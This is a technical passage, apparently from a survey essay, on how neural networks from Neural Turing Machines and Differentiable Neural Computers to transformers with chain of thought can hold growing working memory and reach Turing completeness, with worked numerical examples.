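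This is a clear example of weights that change during a computation and so count as working memory. But it makes the precision problem worse, because a count of n needs n bits, where an LSTM needs about log₂ n. In the 32-bit format, the strength can only represent counts up to 24. At 25 it rounds to exactly 1, and the counter sticks because halving or doubling a distance of zero leaves it at zero. The network also still stores its whole input in the digits of one unit. Cabessa's aim was to show that synapses could hold the contents of a computation, and the construction does that in theory.

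### Adding units instead of digits

The other approach is to limit the digits in each unit and let the number of units grow. In 2021 Stephen Chung and Siegelmann proved that a recurrent network with 54 units of bounded precision can simulate a universal Turing machine if it also has memory modules that grow. Each module is a stack of units that each hold a fixed number of digits. When the working unit fills up, the network moves part of its contents into a new unit on top of the stack, and brings them back when the working unit runs low. At 12 symbols per unit, storing 1,200 symbols takes 100 units. Each step uses only the top of the stack, so the time per step doesn't depend on how much the network has stored.

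A longer tape needs more units but no new weights, because the network always handles the top of the module in the same way. The network is therefore one fixed system, unlike a series of bigger networks for longer inputs. It also falls outside Moore's conjecture, because the number of variables is no longer fixed.

Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, designed a growing stack that also corrects its own errors. Each cell of the stack is a small group of units, one for each possible symbol. The unit for the stored symbol is close to 1, and the rest are close to 0. At every step, each unit takes a weighted mixture of its own value and those of the corresponding units in the cells above and below. The weights determine whether the stack moves down to make room for a new symbol, moves up or stays where it is. The unit then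 subtracts 0.5 and passes the result through a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−Hx)), where H sets the steepness.

The curve pushes values back towards 0 and 1. Suppose a unit should receive a 1 from the cell above, but that cell holds 0.9, the signal to move the stack down is 0.95 instead of 1, and the unit's old value is 0.1. The mixture is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. With H at 20, the curve turns this into 0.9993. The error has shrunk from 0.14 to less than 0.001, whereas a digit stack would multiply its errors by 4.

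Stogin and colleagues proved that, if H is large enough, a network with such a stack stays within any chosen small distance of the pushdown machine it imitates, for strings of any length. They note that the weights need only be close to the ideal ones. In the 2020 paper they said that the argument extends easily to Turing machines, and they later published a version with a proof. In practice the stack needs a maximum size, but raising that maximum doesn't change the weights. The proof assumes weights that match the machine's rule table and doesn't show whether training would find them.

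## Neural networks with a separate memory they can read and write

Stogin and colleagues designed the weights of their stable stack. Six years earlier, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka at Google DeepMind had built a network that learns from examples how to use its memory. Their network, described in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), joins an ordinary neural network, the controller, to a table of numbers that the controller reads and writes at every step.

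In slides for the 2017 machine-learning conference ICLR, Graves listed problems with keeping everything in a network's activations. New information tends to overwrite old information. The number of weights grows with the size of the memory, and doubling the units of an LSTM roughly quadruples its weights. Each item also has a fixed place, which makes it hard to use pointers and therefore variables. The Neural Turing Machine (NTM) that learned to copy sequences had 17,162 weights and a memory table of 128 rows with 20 numbers each, and it would have the same number of weights with a million rows.

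### Reading and writing by degrees

An ordinary computer reads one memory cell at a time. An NTM reads all the rows at once and gives each a weight w(i) between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the result is the weighted sum of the rows M(i):

r = Σ w(i) M(i)

If one row has weight 1 and the rest have 0, the result is exactly that row.

To write, the controller outputs a set of weights, an erase vector e with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each row changes as follows, entry by entry:

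M(i) ← M(i)(1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

A row with weight 0 does not change. A row with weight 1 loses its old contents and takes the value a if every entry of e is 1.

### Choosing a row in four steps

The controller outputs a few numbers, from which a fixed procedure computes the weights in four steps. For example, suppose a table has three rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the head was on row 3 at the previous step. The controller has to read row 2, the row after the one that resembles (1, 0).

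1. Content match. The controller outputs a key k and a strength β. Each row gets a score K, the cosine of the angle between the row and the key, and the weights are w_c(i) = exp(β K(k, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(β K(k, M(j))). With k = (1, 0) and β = 3, the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the weights are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002.
2. Interpolation. A gate g mixes these weights with those from the previous step: w_g = g w_c + (1 − g) w_old. With g = 0.9, the weights become 0.855, 0.043 and 0.102.
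3. Shift. The controller outputs a weight s for each allowed move, and the head moves by a mixture of them: w_s(i) = Σ_j w_g(j) s(i − j). The rows form a circle, so row 1 follows row 3. If s gives 0.9 to moving one row on and 0.1 to staying put, the weights become 0.177, 0.774 and 0.049.
4. Sharpening. The procedure raises each weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescales: w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σ_j w_s(j)^γ. With γ = 3, the weights are 0.012, 0.988 and 0.000.

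Reading with these weights gives (0.012, 0.988), which is close to row 2.

Content matching is useful when the controller already has part of what it is looking for. It doesn't suit a rule such as "multiply x by y", because x and y can have any values and the controller must find them by position. Storing an address inside each row would also allow this, but Graves and colleagues found that built-in shifts were essential for some kinds of generalisation. If the gate g is 0, the head doesn't use content matching and steps from row to row like the head of a Turing machine. With perfectly sharp weights and a supply of new rows, it could do whatever a Turing machine's head does.

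### Why blurred access can be trained

Gradient descent adjusts each weight of the network according to how a small change in it would change the error. If the controller picked a single row, a small change would almost always leave the choice and the error the same, giving no guidance for training. In a weighted read, the derivative of r with respect to w(i) is M(i), so putting a little more weight on row 2 adds a little of row 2 to the result. Gradient descent can therefore shift weight toward row 2 when that would reduce the error, even if the head was mostly reading row 3.

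The drawback is that every access involves every row. With a million rows, the network does arithmetic on all of them at each step, usually to obtain the contents of one. Training also requires storing a record of how the table changed over the whole sequence. Researchers later reduced both the arithmetic and the storage by restricting each read and write to a few rows.

Blurred writes also damage neighbouring rows. If the controller in the example replaces row 2 with (0.5, 0.5), row 2 becomes (0.494, 0.506), but row 1 changes from (1, 0) to (0.994, 0.006). After 50 such writes to row 2, 55% of row 1's original contents would be left. Shifts blur the head's position too. If each move puts 0.8 of the weight on the correct row and 0.1 on each neighbour, the correct row has a weight of about 0.2 after 20 moves without sharpening.

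The four steps work with any number of rows, so a trained controller can use a bigger table. However, content matching gets weaker as the table grows. If one row matches the key perfectly and the other N − 1 rows are at right angles to it, the matching row gets a weight of e^β / (e^β + N − 1), where β is the strength. With β = 10, that is 0.99 for 128 rows and 0.18 for 100,000. The strength has to rise with the logarithm of N to keep this weight from falling, and training on a small table doesn't teach the controller to produce strengths that large.

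### Copying, recalling and sorting

In the copy task, the network sees a series of random 8-bit vectors and then has to reproduce the series without further input. A machine that can't look back at its input needs n bits of memory to copy n bits. Graves and colleagues trained the network on series of 1 to 20 vectors, or at most 160 bits. It then copied series of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 vectors, or 960 bits, its one serious error was to output a vector twice, which made every later vector come out one place late. An LSTM trained on the same series copied up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but failed on series not much longer than that.

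The researchers could see what the NTM had learned by watching the weights of its read and write heads. The write head starts at one row and moves on by one after each vector. When the input ends, the read head jumps back to the starting row by content matching and goes through the same rows in order. This works until all 128 rows are full, after which the write head returns to the beginning and overwrites the first vectors.

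Another task was to copy a series a given number of times and then output an end marker. After training on series of up to ten vectors and up to ten repeats, the NTM could handle series twice as long. With more repeats, it kept copying fairly accurately but lost count and produced the end marker after every repeat beyond the eleventh, even though the table had plenty of room. The network received the number of repeats as a single scaled number, and the researchers suspected that this representation doesn't work beyond the range used in training.

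The NTM also learned to follow a simple kind of pointer. It received a list of items, each made of three 6-bit vectors, followed by one of those items again, and had to output the next item in the list. It came close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. Trained on lists of two to six items, an NTM with a feedforward controller was nearly perfect on lists of 12. At the end of each item, it writes a compressed summary of that item to the next row of memory. When it receives the query, it recomputes the summary, finds the matching row and moves to the row after it.

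The sorting experiment is weaker evidence. The input was always 20 vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and the output was the 16 with the highest priorities, in order. Graves and colleagues didn't report tests on longer lists. The network seemed to use each vector's priority to choose a memory row for it, and then read the rows in order. That method can't easily separate two vectors with almost the same priority, and such pairs are more common in longer lists.

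### The Differentiable Neural Computer

The NTM doesn't record which rows are in use, so new data can overwrite old data, and the network can't release rows it has finished with. It also loses the order of its writes whenever the write head jumps to another part of the table. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, replaced the NTM's shifts with two kinds of record-keeping and called the result the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC).

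The DNC gives each row a usage u between 0 and 1. Writing to a row with weight w changes its usage to u + w − uw, so a row with usage 0.1 goes to 0.91 after a write with weight 0.9. After reading a row, the controller can release it, and the DNC then multiplies the row's usage by 1 − f w_r, where w_r is the read weight and f is a gate that the controller sets.

To find room for new data, the DNC lists the rows from least to most used. The emptiest row gets an allocation weight of 1 − u, where u is its usage. Every other row gets its own 1 − u times the usages of all the rows before it. If three rows have usages of 0.9, 0.1 and 1, their allocation weights are 0.01, 0.9 and 0. The DNC then mixes these weights with a content match, so the controller can either take a new row or update an old one. If every row is full, all the allocation weights are zero and the controller has to release a row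 before it can allocate one. In one test, a DNC with only ten rows copied ten sequences, 50 vectors in all, by reusing its rows.

The DNC also keeps a table L of links, in which L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to row i straight after row j. It updates the links at each write:

L(i, j) ← (1 − w(i) − w(j)) L(i, j) + w(i) p(j)

Here p(j) is the degree to which row j was the last row written, and rows have no links to themselves. If the controller writes to rows 5, 2 and 9 in that order, L(2, 5) and L(9, 2) are close to 1. Multiplying the read weights by L moves a head from row 5 to row 2 and then to row 9, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it backwards. Each read head can combine forward links, backward links and content matching.

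A memory with N rows has N² links, which is 262,144 for 512 rows and a trillion for a million rows. The DNC did as well with only the strongest few links for each row as with all of them, and the work per step then grows roughly as N log N.

The best-known tests used graphs, networks of points joined by labelled connections. The researchers trained DNCs on random graphs and then, without more training, gave them a map of central London's Underground as an unordered list of 84 connections, each with a starting station, a destination and a line. The DNC got 98.8% of the journeys right when it had to follow seven instructions such as "one stop on the Central line". One read head followed the forward links to fetch the instructions in order. The other looked up an incomplete connection, such as (Victoria, blank, Victoria line north), and found the full row, which supplied the missing station.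 That station then went into the next lookup, so the DNC was following pointers from row to row. The best LSTM averaged only 37% on the first and easiest level of training for this task, after almost two million examples.

The DNC answered questions about four-step relationships in a family tree, such as who Freya's maternal great-uncle was, with 81.8% accuracy. It found the shortest route between two Underground stations four steps apart only 55.3% of the time. The same map fits in the memory for both Underground tasks, so a lack of storage can't explain the difference. Finding the shortest route requires a search, and the network had ten steps to plan before it had to start answering.

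The DNC also did well on bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about very short stories. One story reads "John is in the playground. John picked up the football", and the question is where the football is. A single DNC trained on all 20 types got 3.8% of the answers wrong and failed on two types, meaning it got more than 5% of the answers for that type wrong. The best earlier system got 7.5% wrong and failed on six types.

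In the most important test for a memory that grows, Graves and colleagues trained a DNC with 256 rows to follow routes, then changed the number of rows and the size of the graphs. With more rows, the network could handle larger graphs, and it appeared to use all the rows it had. They suggested adding rows automatically whenever even the emptiest row is nearly full, which would in principle make the memory unbounded. A single trained controller could then use a memory that grows, although none of their experiments needed more than 512 rows and content matching would still weaken as the table grew.

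### Stacks, queues and pointers

Others gave networks a more restricted memory. In a stack that Edward Grefenstette and colleagues published in 2015, the controller outputs a vector to add, a strength for adding it and a strength for removing items, with each strength between 0 and 1. A read returns a sum of the top items, weighted by their strengths, going down the stack until the weights total 1. Suppose the controller adds A with strength 1 and then B with strength 0.4. A read gives 0.4B + 0.6A, and removing with strength 0.4 deletes B and leaves A unchanged. As with the NTM, partial strengths make it possible to calculate during training whether a stronger or weaker action would have been better.

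A queue works the same way but returns the oldest item first. After training on sequences of up to 64 symbols, the network with a stack could reverse sequences of up to 128, and the network with a queue could copy them. The stack did not help with copying the longer sequences. Both stores gain a row at every step while the controller's weights stay the same, so their memory is unbounded. But a single stack gives the network only the power of a pushdown machine.

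Karol Kurach, Marcin Andrychowicz and Ilya Sutskever built a neural random-access machine, also in 2015, which stores pointers as data. A pointer is a set of probabilities over all N addresses. If it gives 0.9 to address 4 and 0.1 to address 5, a read returns 0.9 times the contents of cell 4 plus 0.1 times the contents of cell 5. Each cell holds N probabilities, so the whole memory takes N² numbers. The controller receives only the probability that each register holds zero, so its weights don't depend on N and the memory can grow. The machine learned simple tasks on lists and arrays but had trouble with harder ones.

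A universal Turing machine stores its program on the tape with the data. Le built a neural version with an extra memory that holds several sets of weights for the part of the controller that operates the heads. At each step, the network selects a mixture of these sets. This helped with tasks that switch from one procedure to another, such as copying one sequence once and then another several times. An ordinary NTM could get stuck doing only one of the procedures. The data memory can grow, as an NTM's can. The program memory held only a few programs in Le's experiments, and training had to find the weights for each.

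### Why transformers replaced them

All these networks were hard to train. Wayne and Graves (2016) explain in *Differentiable neural computers* that training only compares the network's answers with the right ones, so the controller has to learn to use the memory without direct guidance. If it writes to the wrong rows, its reads return nothing useful, and it gets little information about where it should have written. Graves and colleagues trained the DNC on small graphs first and gradually made them larger. *Implementation and Optimization of Differentiable Neural Computers*, a Stanford student report by Hsin, describes the difficulty of training a DNC well.

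Some of the trouble came from how the DNC addresses its memory. When it releases a row, it lowers the row's usage but leaves the contents in place, so a content match can still find the discarded data. Correcting this and making two other changes to the addressing reduced the DNC's average error on bAbI by 43%.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept the NTM's content-based matching and dropped most of the rest of its design. Its attention reads earlier tokens much as an NTM head reads memory rows. *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (Poggio, 2026) traces this operation back to models of associative memory from around 1970.

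A transformer does not have to learn how to write to its memory, because every token adds a key and a value in each layer and nothing erases them. This also lets the transformer process all the tokens of a text at once during training, which suits modern chips, while an NTM has to finish one step before it can start the next. When the DNC appeared, its largest tables had a few hundred rows and its tasks were mostly artificial, whereas transformers could learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text. Erasable memory came back mainly as storage outside the model. For example, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected a language model to an external store and simulated a universal Turing machine.

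### Memories that change while the model runs

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes a transformer's attention with a formula that helps to explain when such a memory can grow. After t tokens, with keys k_i and values v_i, the memory is

S_t = Σ v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ

and a query q retrieves S_t φ(q). The function φ turns a key into a list of numbers. If the list is finite, S_t is a table of fixed size to which each new token adds an outer product, as in Smolensky's scheme. The exponential function in standard attention corresponds to a list with infinitely many entries, so no finite table can hold S_t. The transformer instead stores every key and value separately, and its memory grows with the text.

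The same paper also treats the transformer's feedforward layers as an associative memory, but a long-term one whose contents are learned during training. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes research that finds such associations in the trained weights, again as outer products.

Storing every token of a long text takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers have tried to compress older tokens into a module whose weights change while the model is in use. An influential example is Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google described at the end of 2024. Its memory is a small network. For each new token, the model computes a key and a value and measures how badly the memory predicts the value from the key. It then updates the memory's weights with a step of gradient descent to reduce that error. The weights change a lot only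 when the token is surprising. They also decay a little at each step, which makes room for new information.

When the memory is a single matrix and each key has length 1, a gradient step of the right size is the same as the rule for overwriting a binding in a fast-weight matrix. Titans extends that rule to a network with several layers.

These weights are working memory because they change during a computation, but their number is fixed. A module with a million 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 million bits, however long the text gets. A bigger module would be a different model and would need new training. This kind of memory works well for the gist of a long document but poorly for the exact digits of a long calculation, because the next token might slightly alter them.

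### A network as the whole computer

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, go further and propose that a neural network should do the work of the processor, the memory and the screen. They describe such a computer with two functions:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t, u_t) and x_{t+1} ~ G(h_t)

Here x_t is the current image on the screen, u_t is what the user does, and h_t is the network's internal state, which serves as its working memory. The network updates its state and then generates the next image, with no underlying operating system or program running.

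The researchers, from Meta AI and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, made prototypes by retraining a video generator. One learned from about 1,100 hours of recorded command-line terminal sessions, divided into clips of about five seconds. The prototypes drew readable text and responded sensibly to commands for a short time, but their main weakness was symbolic computation. The success rate on tests of symbolic computation was 4%, and it rose to 83% when the researchers rewrote the prompts without changing the network. They took this to mean that the network is good at displaying what a prompt specifies and poor at reasoning by itself.

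Zhuge and colleagues agree that a universal neural computer needs memory without a fixed limit. They point out that a particular recurrent network, NTM or DNC with finite precision can't be Turing-complete, because its memory has a fixed size. This is correct for a memory table of any given size, but a DNC controller can use a larger table without retraining, so its limit is more like that of a computer that has run out of memory chips. The video prototypes are more limited, because their state is part of the network and a bigger state would require a bigger network.

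### Turing machines inside the weights

Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, describe the associative Turing machine, a theoretical machine that looks up memory by matching content instead of by numbered address. It repeatedly turns its current state into a query, uses the query to retrieve a weighted mixture of stored values, and computes a new state from the old state and that mixture.

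For example, the machine that adds 1 to a binary number has six rules, one for each combination of two states and three symbols. Each rule becomes a row whose key is the state and symbol and whose value is what to write, where to move and which state comes next. Suppose each key scores one point for a matching state and one for a matching symbol. For the query "carry, 1", the correct rule scores 2, three rules score 1 and two score 0. With β = 10, the correct rule gets a weight of 0.9999, so the lookup is almost exact and rounding can remove the error.

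The table of rules never needs more than six rows, but the tape has to grow. Poggio and Buchet assume that it can, since they say the machine can solve whatever a standard computer can "given enough time and memory". *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, a draft textbook by Poggio (2026), accordingly treats the tape and the rules as separate parts of the construction.

Poggio and Buchet conclude that a transformer is such a machine, with its program in the keys and values and a feedforward network as its processor. This conclusion is too hasty, because a transformer uses tables in its weights to compute the keys and values from the tokens in the context, which makes them working memory as much as program. The theorem also covers only what a transformer could do with suitable weights, and doesn't show whether training produces them.

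Setting the weights without training avoids that uncertainty. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, published in 2023, gives weights that make a transformer behave like a general-purpose computer when its output is repeatedly fed back as input. The input contains both the instructions and the data, so a longer input provides more memory. But the network finds its data by address, and addresses for n positions need at least log₂ n bits. A network with room for 20-bit addresses can use about a million positions. To use more, it needs wider vectors and new weights.

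*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) automates this kind of construction. The software turns a description of a Turing machine into a network that simulates it, without training. It can build a recurrent network of Siegelmann and Sontag's type, whose tape length is limited by the precision of its activations, or a transformer that uses attention and binary addition circuits. A fixed circuit can only add numbers up to a certain length, so the transformer's weights limit how far it can count.

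Each network built this way contains one particular machine, though it could be a universal one. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) uses a universal one, and contrasts this with earlier proofs that needed a different transformer for every task. Its single transformer keeps the same weights for all tasks, and the prompt specifies what to compute. The numbers inside the transformer need more bits as the input gets longer, but for any problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

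## The transformer's context window as a tape

A looped transformer can run a program because it takes its own output as input. A transformer that has to answer at once has no such loop. The text passes through its layers once, and the number of layers is fixed, so a longer text adds parallel computation but no sequential steps.

### What a single pass can compute

Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) compares depth to a program's running time on an ideal parallel computer. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length n, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when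 more than half of its inputs are 1, and each can have any number of inputs.

A transformer layer does little more than add, multiply and average, and a TC⁰ circuit can do each of these at a fixed depth. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) to prove that one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the model's numbers have about log n bits, roughly enough to number the tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), places one pass with a fixed number of bits in AC⁰, the same class without majority gates. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

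TC⁰ includes the multiplication of n-digit numbers, which no finite-state machine can do for every n, but it probably doesn't include everything that finite-state machines can do. One example is tracking the order of five different cups in a row through a long list of moves that each rearrange the row. A finite-state machine can do this with 120 states, one for each possible order, but *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes the problem as widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. Merging neighbouring moves in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, shortens the work to ten rounds for 1,024 moves and 20 for a million. A deeper transformer can therefore handle longer lists this way, but no fixed depth is enough for all of them.

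The model has enough memory for this task but too few computation steps. Seven bits can record the order of the cups, and the whole list of moves stays in the window.

Other problems that probably lie outside TC⁰ include deciding whether a network of one-way links has a route from one point to another, and checking whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction. These claims are all conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of n.

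He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a version of the cups problem with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote down the running result after each move solved lists of 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased those notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the level of guessing. Models without notes did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers handled longer lists before failing. The researchers also proved that any transformer whose notes are replaced with something unrelated to their content, such as filler tokens, can do no better than the best fixed-depth circuit.

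Erasing the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models working on competition mathematics lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows that these models rely on their written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the problems can't be solved without it, because nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on them.

### Replaying a Turing machine from its log

Each token a model writes goes through all the layers on the next pass, so writing T tokens gives the model T successive passes. The tokens also stay in the window, where the model can look them up. The model's output can therefore serve as the kind of append-only log that can replace a rewritable tape.

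For the machine that adds 1 to 1011, each entry records the new state, the symbol written and the move, with +1 for right and −1 for left:

| Step | Head at cell | Symbol there | Source of the symbol | Entry written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | input | right, 1, +1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | input | right, 0, +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | input | right, 1, +1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | input | right, 1, +1 |
| 4 | 5 | blank | past the end of the input | carry, blank, −1 |
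| 5 | 4 | 1 | entry 3 | carry, 0, −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | entry 2 | carry, 0, −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | entry 1 | halted, 1, −1 |

The latest entry for each cell gives the tape's contents, 1100, though the log never lists the whole tape in one place. To write an entry, the model needs the current state, which is in the previous entry, and the symbol under the head. It finds the symbol by adding up the moves so far to get the head's position and then looking up the latest entry for that cell. A feedforward layer then applies the rule table.

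Attention computes only averages, so it can't add up the moves directly. At step 5 the five earlier moves add up to 3, but their average is 0.6. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to length 1. The model pairs the average with 1 divided by the number of entries. It can compute that fraction by spreading attention evenly over the entries and a start marker that alone carries the value 1, with a small correction for the marker. A tape head three cells from its starting point gives (0.6, 0.2) after five entries and (0.3, 0.1) after ten. These pairs point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical, and the model can match entries that refer to the same cell even if they were made at different times.

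The model must then choose the latest matching entry. Lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), *Transformers and Turing Machines*, give a score that does this in one attention operation:

score(j) = 2hc_j − c_j² + j/(2(i + 1))

Here h is the cell under the head, c_j is the cell where entry j was made, and i is the current step. The sum of the first two terms is highest when c_j equals h and is 1 lower for a neighbouring cell. The last term is always less than a half, so it only breaks ties between entries for the same cell, in favour of the later one.

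Suppose a longer program brings the head back to cell 4 at step 11. Entry 3 left a 1 there and entry 5 replaced it with a 0. Entry 3 scores 16.13, entry 5 scores 16.21, and no entry for another cell scores more than 15.5. If attention puts all its weight on the highest score, the model correctly reads 0.

Real transformers use softmax, which turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials. With a gap of 0.08, the two entries would split the weight about 52 to 48, and the model would read a mixture of 0 and 1. Multiplying all the scores by 55 would raise the correct entry's share to 99%. But the gap shrinks as the log grows, so the right entry gets harder to find even though the whole tape is still in the window. After a million entries, reaching 99% would take a factor of about 4.6 million.

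### What the universality theorems assume

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) gave the first proof that transformers are Turing complete, and *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) developed it further. For every Turing machine, the proof constructs a transformer that accepts the same inputs. It assumes unlimited-precision activations and hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score or splits it equally among scores tied for highest.

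Pérez and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a transformer needs no external memory to be universal. This is true, but the model's own output serves the same purpose and grows at every step. For the output to work as a tape, the model also needs information about token positions. They proved that without it, their transformer cannot distinguish two strings that contain each letter in the same proportions, such as ab and aabb.

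Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is closer to current language models and writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. It assumes hard attention, about log n bits of precision, a slightly generalised layer normalisation, and tokens that attend only to the tokens before them. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate the transformer without much loss of time. The length of the chain therefore determines what such a transformer can do:

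| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything finite-state machines can do, but only problems solvable in roughly n² steps |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the class P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

For an input of a million tokens, log n is only about 20, so very short notes add almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens by storing those tokens and recomputing everything else, using only about log n cells of extra space. The activations for earlier tokens take up a lot of memory in a real computer, but the model can recompute them from the text.

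*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that a transformer with T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, without needing its precision to grow. However, the token vectors must get longer as the text does, so a longer computation requires a bigger model. The positional encodings also depend on the problem.

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (ICLR 2026), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) gave the first proof of Turing completeness for one fixed transformer with softmax attention. Softmax attention is poorly suited to picking out a single token but good at counting, because an even average over the context gives the share of tokens of a given kind. They therefore simulated a machine with counters instead of a tape. Each token names the transition the machine has just made, and a counter's value is its total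 increases minus its total decreases.

Two counters are enough for universal computation but extremely slow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that the chain of thought in this construction grows exponentially with the running time of the Turing machine. Jiang and colleagues also multiply the attention scores by log n, so attention gets sharper as the text length n grows. For ordinary inputs, their construction needs relative positional encodings, which adjust attention according to the distance between tokens. Without them, it can handle inputs that repeat a single letter but can't recognise palindromes.

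Brösamle and Eckstein kept the log and made the search robust to rounding. Their transformer finds the latest entry for a cell by binary search, using more layers for longer logs. Every activation is meant to be −1, 0 or 1, and a correction step after each attention operation restores any activation that has drifted by up to a quarter. The 16-bit format that many models use is accurate enough for windows of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the window length, so this is a family of networks rather than one fixed system, although doubling the window adds only a fixed number of layers.

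### A window no longer than the tape

A log can be far longer than the tape it replaces. A machine that counts in binary from zero to 2⁵⁰ needs only about 50 cells, but it takes more than 10¹⁵ steps, and its log would need an entry for each step.

Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that the context window only has to grow with the space a computation uses, however long it runs. WINDOW[s(n)] is the class of problems that a transformer with fixed weights and fixed precision can solve on inputs of length n if it attends only to the last O(s(n)) tokens and can write any number of tokens. SPACE[s(n)] is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with O(s(n)) cells. The two classes are equal if s(n) is at least n.

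The easy half of the proof simulates the transformer on a Turing machine. The machine keeps the current window on its tape, computes the next token, adds it and deletes the oldest one, so a transformer with a window of s(n) tokens can compute only what a Turing machine can compute with about s(n) tape cells.

The other half uses a Post machine, a controller with a queue, which can imitate a Turing machine by cycling the tape's contents through the queue. The transformer's context window is the queue, with the oldest token at the front, and each new token pushes the oldest one out. Each token holds one symbol and the controller's state. The transformer needs only one layer with one attention head, which fetches the symbol from the oldest token. The feedforward network combines that symbol with the state in the newest token to produce the next token.

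Suppose the queue holds 1011, with a mark on the last digit to show where the head is, and the machine is in state *carry*. The controller copies the digits from the front to the back, holding each one until it has read the next. When it reads the marked 1, it is still holding the third digit, also a 1. The rule is to write 0 and move left, so the controller writes the held 1 with the mark on it and then writes a 0. The queue now contains 1010 with the mark on the third digit, which is the correct configuration. Each step of the Turing machine takes one full pass through the queue, so a computation of t steps in s cells needs about t × s tokens.

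The equality is the most precise version of the claim that general computation needs growing memory. By the space hierarchy theorem, some problems need more than linear space, so a fixed transformer can't solve them with a window proportional to the input, however long it reasons. Only the window has to grow much. The weights stay the same, and the positional encoding changes only because it has to point to the oldest token, which is further back in a longer window. Since the encoding depends on the window's length, someone must know in advance how much space the computation will need. The proof also uses hard attention.

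In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang greatly reduced the number of tokens by using many queues. Each tape becomes two stacks, and each stack is spread over several levels of queues, each larger than the last by the same factor. The top of the stack is in the smallest queues, which cycle quickly. When a level fills, half of its contents move to the next level, and when it empties, it gets some back. The large queues are slow, but the machine rarely uses them. On average, each simulated step takes about s^(6k/K) tokens, where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads multiplied by the number of layers.

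For a machine with two tapes and a million cells, a transformer with K = 24 needs about 1,000 tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Li and Wang point out that K is in the thousands for modern language models, which would make the slowdown negligible. But each token in their construction holds one symbol from every queue. With 6,000 queues, the vocabulary would need more than 2^6000 tokens, so the result is much more practical when K is small. Each head looks back only a fixed distance, and the distances grow by a constant factor, so the method doesn't need to compare every token with every other.

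### Throwing away finished work

A simpler way to save space is to keep a log for a while, then write down the current state of the computation and delete everything before it. For the machine that adds 1, a summary after step 5 would record that the state is *carry*, the tape is 1010 and the head is at cell 3. The model can continue from that summary alone.

The timing matters. Suppose a machine uses 100 cells for a million steps. If the model writes a 100-token summary after every 100 steps, the summaries double the total number of tokens to two million, and the window never holds more than about 300. Summaries after every ten steps would add ten million tokens, while waiting 10,000 steps would make the window more than 10,000 tokens long. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that summaries spaced in proportion to their own length keep the window proportional to the space used and the total number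 of tokens proportional to the running time. For the same example, and ignoring constant factors, the constructions compare as follows:

| Construction | Window | Tokens written | What else grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log (Merrill and Sabharwal) | 1 million | 1 million | Precision, with the log of the running time |
| One queue (Li and Wang) | 100 | 100 million | Only the positional encoding |
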